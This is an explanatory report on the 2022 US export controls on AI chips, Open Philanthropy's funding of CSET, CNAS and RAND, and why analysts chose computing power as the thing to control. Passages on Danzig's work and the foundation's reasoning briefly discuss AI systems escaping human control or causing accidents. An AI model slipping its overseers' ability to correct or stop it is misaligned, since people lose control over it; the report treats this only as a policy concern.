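# Philanthropically Funded Think Tanks and the Origins of the US AI Chip Controls

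## What did the October 2022 chip controls do, and which groups are said to have shaped them?

On 7 October 2022 the United States Department of Commerce announced new export controls, which legally require sellers to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. The controls cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the equipment needed to make them. Much of the published analysis behind the controls came from a few American research groups, above all the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET opened in January 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about the risks of advanced AI. Journalists and critics have since asked how far Open Philanthropy's money and concerns shaped American policy towards China.

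### What the United States announced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, listed nine measures in its press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them, to supply a Chinese supercomputer, or to equip a Chinese factory that made chips above a set level of sophistication. American citizens and firms needed a licence to help such a factory at all, even by servicing its machines. The equipment rules took effect on the day of the announcement and the chip rules two weeks later.

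In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explained how the parts of the rule work together. If the United States had only stopped selling chips, Chinese buyers would have turned to Chinese designers, and the extra revenue would have helped those designers catch up. So the rule also bars factories around the world from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers, denies China the equipment to make them at home, and denies Chinese toolmakers the American components needed to build that equipment. Each measure relies on a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that a rival needs, cannot replace, and can obtain only from a few countries or firms.

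Earlier controls had mostly targeted single companies. In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, citing its evasion of sanctions on Iran. In 2020 it restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, citing its support for the Chinese military. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes these efforts as "scattershot" and the comprehensive approach of 2022 as new. The aim of American policy had also changed, from staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies to a wider lead in advanced chips. Three weeks before the 2022 controls were announced, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips.

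The rule also stopped trying to distinguish Chinese civilian buyers from military ones. To explain why, Allen cites a failed restriction from 2015, when the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies bought the chips instead, and the university's later supercomputers still ran on the banned processors.

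Still, the rule changed the scope of the controls more than their method. It extended five existing parts of the export regulations, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the tightening of chip controls to 2018, well before most of the research discussed in later sections.

### AI chips and who makes them

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that can carry billions of switches called transistors. An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI calculations. It does many of them at once, whereas an ordinary computer's central processor works through its calculations one after another. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, which engineers first designed for rendering video. The October 2022 controls most affected two Nvidia chips, the A100, from 2020, and the H100, from 2022.

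Developers train an AI model by feeding it data until it picks up the patterns in the data. For the largest models this takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. People in the field call the computing power used to train and run AI "compute". The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of Meta, which was then building a machine with 16,000 graphics processors. Chips in such a machine must constantly pass data to one another, so the October rule covered only chips that both calculated and communicated above set speeds, and a fast chip for a games console stayed legal to export.

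No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs them, and in 2022 it had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to a brokerage estimate cited by CSIS. Like most chip designers, Nvidia leaves the manufacturing to others, and in 2023 only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea could make the most advanced chips. Their factories coat a thin wafer, project a circuit pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etch the pattern in. The process involves thousands of steps and can take two months. A single machine can cost more than $100 million, and the machines come from a handful of firms, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States.

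America's leverage therefore lay in chip designs, design software and chipmaking machines. When the controls were announced, American factories made about 12 percent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced, according to the *American Journal of International Law* note. But no advanced chip factory could run without American technology. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers might learn to do without American parts and then sell to China freely, so the United States pressed both governments to adopt their own controls.

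### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List and whether the list requires a licence for the destination country. The exporter then makes two further checks, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*. End-user controls depend on who will receive the goods. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people the government considers a security risk. End-use controls depend on what the goods are for, so even an ordinary pump needs a licence if the seller knows it will go into a chemical weapons plant.

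The October 2022 rule put AI chips and some chipmaking equipment on the control list for China. It also added end-use controls for supercomputers and advanced chip factories, so even unlisted goods could need a licence if they were going to one of those facilities.

The outcome of a licence application to the bureau depends heavily on the policy under which officials review it. Officials can decide either way under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. In October 2022 the bureau applied the presumption of denial to Chinese-owned chip factories and case-by-case review to foreign multinationals' factories in China, such as Samsung's. Allen said the new licence requirement for AI chips was in practice a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026)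 quotes some lawyers who likewise describe a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports.

However, an administration can lift the ban without asking Congress. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

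The remaining tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Before October 2022, TSMC made advanced chips in Taiwan for Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips. Neither company is American, and the chips never entered the United States. But TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so under the new rule TSMC needs an American licence to make such chips for a Chinese customer. A factory that ignored the requirement would risk losing its supply of American equipment.

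### The groups and their concerns

A think tank studies public policy and publishes advice on it, but has no power to make policy. Some are part of universities, and most are funded by a mix of donations from foundations and rich individuals, corporate gifts, and government grants or contracts. Funders often give money for a particular project. Allen's report, for instance, includes a note thanking Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a statement that the report's views are the author's alone.

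Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It directed more than $4 billion between 2014 and the name change, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community among its causes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and part of it gives priority to the risks of advanced AI.

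CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy launched, studies the security implications of new technologies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence and foreign policy think tank in Washington. RAND is far larger and older, and works mainly for the US government but also takes philanthropic grants. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission) was a public body that Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Schmidt chaired it. Its final report in 2021 warned that an adversary with a lasting lead in chips could gain the "upper hand in every domain of warfare".

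That warning reflects the security framing of AI, which treats advanced AI mainly as a matter of national security and rivalry between states. In this framing, the danger is that a hostile government will have better AI than one's own. A separate concern is about accidents, in which an AI system does serious harm that nobody intended, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. Either could happen in a Californian laboratory as easily as in a Chinese one, and a larger American lead would not by itself prevent it.

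The two concerns are easy to confuse because one person can hold both and both can support the same measure. A limit on chips restrains whoever lacks them, whichever concern motivates it. In October 2022 the government justified the controls only on security and human rights grounds, citing Chinese weapons design, military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens. Its announcement did not mention accidents or loss of control. CSET also described export controls on chips in arms-control terms, as possible "nonproliferation tools" for the United States and a few democratic allies.

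### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act and creates the AI Commission. |
| January 2019 | CSET opens at Georgetown. |
| May 2019 | The Commerce Department puts Huawei on the Entity List. |
| 2020 | The department extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and in December puts SMIC on the Entity List. |
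| March 2021 | The AI Commission issues its final report. |
| August 2022 | President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. The government tells Nvidia and its rival AMD that it is restricting sales of their best chips to China. |
| 7 October 2022 | The department announces the controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. |
| October 2023 | It tightens them to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China. |
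| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and puts 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List. |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. |
| May 2025 | The second Trump administration rescinds it. |
| August 2025 | The administration approves sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. |
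| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. |
| January 2026 | The H200 moves to case-by-case review, with a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the United States. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries. |

Nvidia's redesigns explain several of these dates. Within weeks of the October 2022 announcement, the company was marketing the A800, a version of the A100 whose connection to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. The 2023 update ended this workaround, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

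US officials took longer to address the renting of chips. In 2023, no US control prevented a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 from renting one in a data centre abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted the practice, but it was dropped after the change of administration. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials feared that buyers would pass chips on.

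### Who paid, who argued, who decided

Accounts of the controls often conflate who paid for the research, who argued for restricting chips, and who decided to restrict them. Grant records can show who paid, and dated publications can show who argued for restrictions. It is much harder to establish why officials decided as they did, and a sequence of grant, report and rule is not enough to prove influence. Allen's report had a philanthropic funder and argued strongly for the controls, but he published it after the government had announced them, so it cannot have caused them.

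The agency that issues a rule may not have written it. The Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it.

The government issued the October 2022 controls as an "interim final" rule, which it can enforce before the public has finished commenting. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, reports that the bureau said it did this partly because advance notice would have let buyers stockpile. Outsiders who influenced the first version must therefore have done so before it appeared, whether through published work, private advice or colleagues who had taken jobs in government.

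## Why did a philanthropy worried about AI risk pay for national security research?

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET. The foundation expected governments to make large decisions about AI, and it wanted the officials making them to understand how AI systems could go wrong by accident. It also warned that pursuing technological superiority could make AI more dangerous. In October 2022, the United States imposed the chip controls to widen its technological lead.

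### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page in its grants database. It expected AI to benefit society overall but saw risks from unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. It also thought that if research kept moving quickly, more people would demand that governments act. Governments might respond with major funding or regulation. The details were hard to foresee in 2019 but could greatly affect how much good or harm AI did. The foundation concluded that good advice to policymakers was one of the most promising ways to reduce the danger.

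This is an argument for having advisers in place, not for any particular policy. The page never mentions chips or export controls. It lists three main goals for CSET: to assess technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers; to write reports and briefings with practical options; and to prepare staff and students for policy jobs. The first goal made China an obvious subject from the start, and William Hannas, one of the founding staff, had been a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA.

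The foundation called the grant "an excellent bet" under its "hits-based" approach to giving. Like a venture capitalist, a hits-based funder accepts many failures because one great success can be worth more than all of them cost. CSET therefore needed only a fair chance of improving some very important decisions. The grant was large by the foundation's standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment, but the foundation was spending less each year on AI risk than on global health or scientific research.

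### Jason Matheny, the founding team and Oxford

Open Philanthropy funded CSET in large part because of its first director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, and was a member of the AI Commission. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. It also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology.

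The foundation also cited a reason unrelated to security, its belief that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, the central idea of effective altruism. Matheny had worked for years in global health and had co-founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research into growing meat from cells. The foundation thought nobody else combined these qualities with such strong government experience.

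Most of the founding team came from government or from security studies. Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest court. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity between states. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

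Toner was also one of three early CSET staff with ties to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, and it became one of the main academic centres for people worried about advanced AI. Matheny had worked there before joining IARPA. Toner had been an affiliate of the institute's Center for the Governance of AI while she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI. Carrick Flynn had helped run the institute's work on AI governance, and later wrote about export controls at CSET.

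These ties show that concern about advanced AI reached CSET through its staff as well as its funding. But they were not typical of the team. Open Philanthropy profiled seven of Matheny's colleagues when it announced the grant, and only Toner's profile mentions Oxford's AI governance group.

### Danzig's warning about superiority

Open Philanthropy took part of its reasoning from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepts that the American military has strong reasons to seek better technology than any rival, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superiority is usually justified as a way to deter attacks, but it cannot deter accidents because nobody chooses to have them.

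Danzig expects accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects" from technologies that are complex, opaque and new. An emergent effect is a property of a whole system that is not found in any single part. His example is World War I, which he sees as an emergent consequence of how states had adapted to new technology.

Danzig then argues that the pursuit of superiority makes such trouble more likely. Other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after its invention. As more of them use it, their systems interact in more ways, and some will care less about safety than the United States does or have less money to spend on it. An American advance therefore increases the risk that someone loses control of a dangerous system. He thinks nobody can reliably estimate this risk and sees no way to eliminate it.

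In Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), Danzig argues that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. He is responding to military officials, who often say that a human will always have the final say before a weapon fires. He wants engineers to design machines on the assumption that the operator may fail. His model is the protection that governments built around nuclear weapons, from physical locks to arms control treaties, although nuclear weapons were easier to contain than AI or genetic engineering.

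For the same reason, Danzig also argues that the military should plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and should build systems that can fail without causing a catastrophe and then recover. His most demanding proposal is for the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, because a virus or an AI system that escapes in one country can harm another. He suggests agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties.

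Open Philanthropy endorsed this argument when it explained the CSET grant. It agreed that national security officials are "often overly focused on technological superiority". It thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, including arms races and the temptation to strike first before losing a weapon. It wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse".

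That sentence is in tension with the October 2022 controls, which were meant to widen an American lead. Someone defending the foundation's consistency could point to the word "single-minded", since neither Danzig nor the foundation asked the United States to give up its lead. They could also cite Danzig's own reasoning that if the danger grows as technology spreads to less careful owners, slowing its spread should reduce the danger. But Danzig assumed that technology would spread anyway, and he proposed cooperating with rivals on safety. An embargo makes that cooperation harder to negotiate, gives the rival a reason to race, and does nothing about accidents in American laboratories.

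The passage therefore counts against the simple story that a foundation set up a think tank to get chip controls, and against any claim that the controls were clearly what the foundation had hoped for.

But the foundation had helped pay for Danzig's report, so the report was not independent support for the foundation's view. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $260,000 for Danzig to revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Helen Toner investigated the grant for the foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended it mainly because it already agreed with many of Danzig's concerns. It also thought a former Navy Secretary was a particularly good person to raise them with security officials. A year later Open Philanthropy said that the money had "allowed Dr. Danzig to produce" the report, but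 in its case for CSET it disclosed only that it had funded "outreach about the report".

The choice of messenger did bring the argument to its intended audience. When CNAS launched the report in June 2018, the panel included a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an official from the Pentagon's research agency and a programme manager from IARPA.

### What the foundation thought could go wrong

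Open Philanthropy listed both hopes and doubts about CSET. It said the dangers of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early for anyone to give policymakers useful advice. It also said any new organisation would meet unforeseen problems.

The foundation also worried that CSET could bring about regulation by drawing officials' attention to AI as a security matter. In 2019, it thought heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature and harmful, but it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. The controls that followed are only partly the outcome it feared, because they restrict who can buy the hardware but not what American developers can build.

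The remaining risk was that Matheny would leave. The foundation said it would need to reconsider its support if he did. He left in 2021 for a post in the White House, and Murdick took over. The foundation renewed its support that August with one of the largest grants in CSET's history. It also kept backing Matheny, who became president of RAND in 2022. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, citing his past work at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

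### Grants before and after October 2022

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures pays for most of them, so both publish records of those grants. The records show a clear change around the time of the controls.

Before October 2022, about $102 million of the $108 million went to CSET (see the "before" rows of the table below). The smaller grants mostly concerned safety. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records a $540,000 contract with a Washington consulting firm for a report on how the Pentagon could better check that its AI systems work as intended. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a $101,187 grant for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese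 and European experts. The group was to look for ways to prevent military AI from starting a war by miscalculation, which is close to what Danzig had recommended.

CNAS received its first large AI grant in July 2022, less than three months before the controls. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists the amount as $5,149,398 over three years, but that figure was updated in April 2024 and the original award may have been different. Because research takes time to commission, write and publish, the grant could have paid for very little before the controls appeared.

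The large grants to RAND all came afterwards. The only earlier AI grant to RAND in these records appears to be $30,751 from Open Philanthropy for Andrew Lohn, who later moved to CSET, to explore ways of checking AI systems. The five dated grants since April 2023 total $27 million. Matheny spent part of this money on a technology policy training programme and a new centre for studying China.

The only grant in the table made specifically for chip export controls dates from 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $240,597 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on technology and national security. In *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025), the institute says it will investigate why the existing controls fail and how government agencies could enforce them better. The grant serves both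 concerns distinguished in the previous section, since the funder files it under risks from advanced AI and the institute describes it as a way to keep powerful chips from "malicious actors".

Two other recipients work on related questions. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million for a think tank that studies compute governance, among other subjects. Open Philanthropy recommended $154,801 for the research group Rethink Priorities to study AI governance, with a focus on security features in hardware.

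The table leaves out grants for placing staff in government, such as the fellowships run by the Horizon Institute.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | October 2022 controls | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2017 | CNAS | $260,000 | Danzig's report and speeches | Before | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2018 | CNAS | $400,352 | Further outreach by Danzig | Before | Good Ventures |
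| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years | Before | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | WestExec | $540,000 | Report on checking military AI | Before | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | CNAS | $116,744 | AI and security projects | Before | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | Before | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Before | Open Philanthropy |
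| July 2022 | CNAS | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years | Before | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Policy training and research fund | After | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Emerging technology, including a China centre | After | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Policy training and research fund | After | Good Ventures |
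| August 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | After | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 | General support, over two years | After | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Policy training, graduate school, China centre and research fund | After | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 (announced) | Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | Enforcement of AI chip export controls | After | Open Philanthropy |

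### How much CSET received

The best available total for the foundation's grants to CSET is $101.92 million, the sum of the three grants in the foundation's database. CSET reports more than $100 million, and the Washington Examiner reports $97 million for 2019 to 2021. The launch grant was $55 million.

The Examiner's number is probably the launch grant plus the $42 million that CSET announced in August 2021, without the $8 million grant of January 2021. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, correctly calls the August award the third round of funding. The foundation's figure for that award is about $3 million lower than CSET's, and neither organisation explains the gap. The foundation awarded all of this money between 2019 and 2021, but it was meant to last until 2025.

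Both 2021 grants were for general support, meaning the foundation did not tie them to particular projects. Murdick said this let CSET's researchers choose the most important topics instead of working to short-term deadlines.

### Who else paid

In its annual report, CSET (2023) groups its donors by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only donor that gave more than $100 million. The Musk, NobleReach and Hewlett foundations each gave between $1 million and $6 million. The Diller–von Furstenberg and Patrick J. McGovern foundations gave between $500,000 and $1 million, and the Sloan and Rockefeller foundations, Effective Giving and the Rob Granieri Fund gave less.

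These ranges imply that Open Philanthropy supplied between 82 and 95 percent of the donations. The list includes no government, defence contractor or technology company, though some of the foundations' money came from fortunes made in the technology industry. Several of the other gifts were for work unrelated to chips. CSET says Hewlett's $5 million was for its project on AI and cybersecurity, and it used McGovern's money for the same field.

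CNAS has a much wider range of donors. Grantable's compilation of tax filings, *Center for a New American Security Inc*, shows that 32 funders gave it $12.2 million between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, $3.5 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* records a 2024 grant for both a project on competition with China in quantum technology and AI and unofficial talks with China and Russia about military AI.

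The tax filings cover grants from foundations and other non-profit bodies, so they miss much of the money from companies and governments. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, reports in its profile *Center for a New American Security* that CNAS received $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman, and another $2.8 million from the European Union and foreign governments, including those of Japan, South Korea and Germany. It also lists an Apple vice president on the CNAS board, although a board seat is not a donation.

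Open Philanthropy's money makes up most of RAND's foundation grants but not most of its budget. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* shows $50 million in grants between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of this, all in 2023 and 2024, probably including a $14 million gift from Open Philanthropy for work on biosecurity. The next largest donors were Columbia University ($3 million) and Founders Pledge ($1 million), a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. These figures exclude government contracts, RAND's main source of income.

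A second donor worried about advanced AI has since joined Open Philanthropy in funding RAND. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists about $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

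## Why did the analysts choose computing power as the thing to control?

In CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann make the technical case for controlling AI hardware. They argue that governments cannot usefully control general-purpose AI software, data or algorithms, and that leading AI systems need enormous amounts of computation. Only chips that are both specialised for AI and made with recent technology can supply that computation at a tolerable cost. The United States and a few allied democracies dominate the production of those chips, so export controls could work on hardware.

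The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If China could get the same results with better algorithms or a larger number of old chips, controlling new chips would achieve little.

### Why not software, data or algorithms

CSET first argued against controlling software in a letter to the Commerce Department dated 10 January 2019, the month the centre opened. The department had asked for comments on controlling emerging technologies. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) replied that AI software was a poor target because it is easy to steal and hard to define in law. A rule would have to list the algorithms, models and datasets it covered. Matheny expected conscientious researchers to share less than the rule allowed, while others exploited its vagueness. He also argued that controls would reduce the export revenue that pays for industry research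 and make American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) distinguished general-purpose software from software for a particular job. General-purpose software is mostly free libraries that American companies publish online, which Flynn compared to a machinist's shop where engineers make specialised tools. Companies usually fight software piracy, but they want everyone to copy these libraries. Flynn supported controls on software trained for jobs such as censorship, and on militarily sensitive data, but thought existing rules already covered them.

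Flynn's division soon looked incomplete because he assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task. Later in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a trained system that could continue either a news report or a poem. Such a system is neither a free library nor a single-purpose tool, and its owner has good commercial reasons to guard it. Even so, a thief can copy the whole system as a file, which cannot be done with ten thousand chips.

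The three inputs got their standard name slightly later, in August 2020, when CSET published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* by Ben Buchanan, one of its founding staff. The triad is computing power, algorithms and data, and Buchanan wanted policymakers to remember one sentence about it: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and kept the best material. They designed an algorithm with 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word, then ran it on powerful computers for days while its predictions improved.

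Buchanan says computer scientists had long used the division. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018) attributed the AI boom to large datasets, better methods and faster processors. Analysts disagreed about which of these mattered most. CNAS (2018) compared data to the coal and oil of earlier industrial revolutions. Ernst, who was outside CSET, used the same three inputs in *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2020) to explain why China's AI industry needed advanced chips.

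One reason to single out computing power from the rest of the triad is that it is easier to measure. In *AI and compute* (2018), a study of how much computation the largest AI projects had used, OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable", whereas new ideas and data are difficult to track. OpenAI was looking for something to measure, but the same property helps a licensing office, which can count chips, set a threshold for their speed and ask who is buying them. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) later concluded that compute is "a particularly effective point of intervention" compared with data and algorithms.

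### How much computation leading AI needs

OpenAI's study also supplied the main evidence that leading AI needs huge amounts of computation. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip historically did, it would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI selected well-known projects that used a lot of computation for their time, so the trend shows how much computation the most ambitious laboratories used, which may be more than their results required.

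Khan and Mann's estimate of the cost has a weaker basis. They write that training a leading system can take a month and cost $100 million. Khan's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), gives a range of $5 million to $100 million for the leading systems of Google's DeepMind laboratory, including AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go. His source is a post on the blogging site Towards Data Science. But an overestimate would not have mattered for long. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate costs rise tenfold in under three years, so even if $100 million was ten times too high in 2020, it was about right by 2023.

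Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the argument. A month after Khan and Mann published their report, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reported that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance on a standard image-recognition test had halved every 16 months since 2012, and was now 44 times lower. So a country with a fixed stock of chips can keep improving. If it has a forty-fourth of the computation that some result requires today, it can get that result in about seven years.

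However, the leaders can use the better algorithms too. In the 16 months it took algorithms to become twice as efficient, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 26-fold, according to OpenAI's earlier figures. A country without new chips could reproduce old results with less and less computing power and still fall further behind the leaders. On this reasoning, chip controls delay a rival but don't stop it. The value of the delay depends on whether the danger comes from having the best AI or from having AI that is good enough for some purpose, such as surveillance.

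CSET's case against controlling software makes this objection stronger. If nobody can contain algorithms, China benefits from every efficiency gain that anyone publishes. Khan and Mann limited their claim to cutting-edge systems that need a lot of computation, which partly answers the objection. But Khan's brief, Matheny's letter and Flynn's paper do not discuss gains in efficiency.

Others doubted that the growth in computation could last. Less than two months after OpenAI published its study, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long it could continue. CSET later concluded in *AI and Compute* that the trend was "unsustainable" because of cost, the supply of hardware and engineering difficulties, so progress over the following decade could not rely exclusively on more computation. This is a reason to expect algorithms to matter more, but chips would still be important,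 since the amount of computation needed can stay very large even if its growth slows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware in the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion.

### Why specialised chips

AI training mostly repeats simple arithmetic on huge numbers of values, and the calculations rarely depend on one another, so AI chips can do many of them at once. The chips also use less precise numbers, which require fewer transistors, and read data from memory faster.

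Khan and Mann estimate that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times as fast and efficient as central processors for AI. They equate a thousandfold gain, which takes about ten doublings, with 26 years of ordinary progress. Central processors have doubled in efficiency every 2.6 years since 2000, according to the summary of the report in Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan* (2020).

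The 26-year figure applies to a very favourable case. Khan's brief gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times for training, and a tenfold gain equals less than nine years of improvement. The doubling time has held up quite well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt in AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year, which means it doubled about every 2.4 years.

The need for specialised chips is the least contested part of the argument. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* points out that developers can train AI on the graphics cards sold for home computers, but everyone working at the frontier uses AI chips. Factories also make both with much the same equipment, so a country that cannot make good AI chips would struggle to make good graphics cards.

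### What an older chip would cost

It is harder to say how much worse an old AI chip is than a new one. Khan and Mann built a model that estimates the cost of the same chip design in each generation of manufacturing technology from 90 nanometres to 5. These numbers refer loosely to transistor size, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. For each generation, the model adds the cost of producing the chip to the cost of running it for three years, which they take to be a typical chip's lifespan.

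Khan and Mann based their cost estimate on Nvidia's P100, a chip with an area of 610 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres, a chip of that size would hold 90.7 billion transistors. They estimated that TSMC would charge about $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer, which yields about 71 of these chips, so each would cost $238 to manufacture. Design adds $108 per chip, and testing and packaging add $80, for a total of $426.

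If a factory makes the same 90.7 billion transistors at 16 nanometres, the wafer costs less than a quarter as much, but the transistors take up almost six times the area. A wafer yields only 12 copies of the design, at $331 each. The table shows the prices TechSpot reported for four generations in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per wafer.

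| Generation | Mass production began | Price per wafer | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | 22 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

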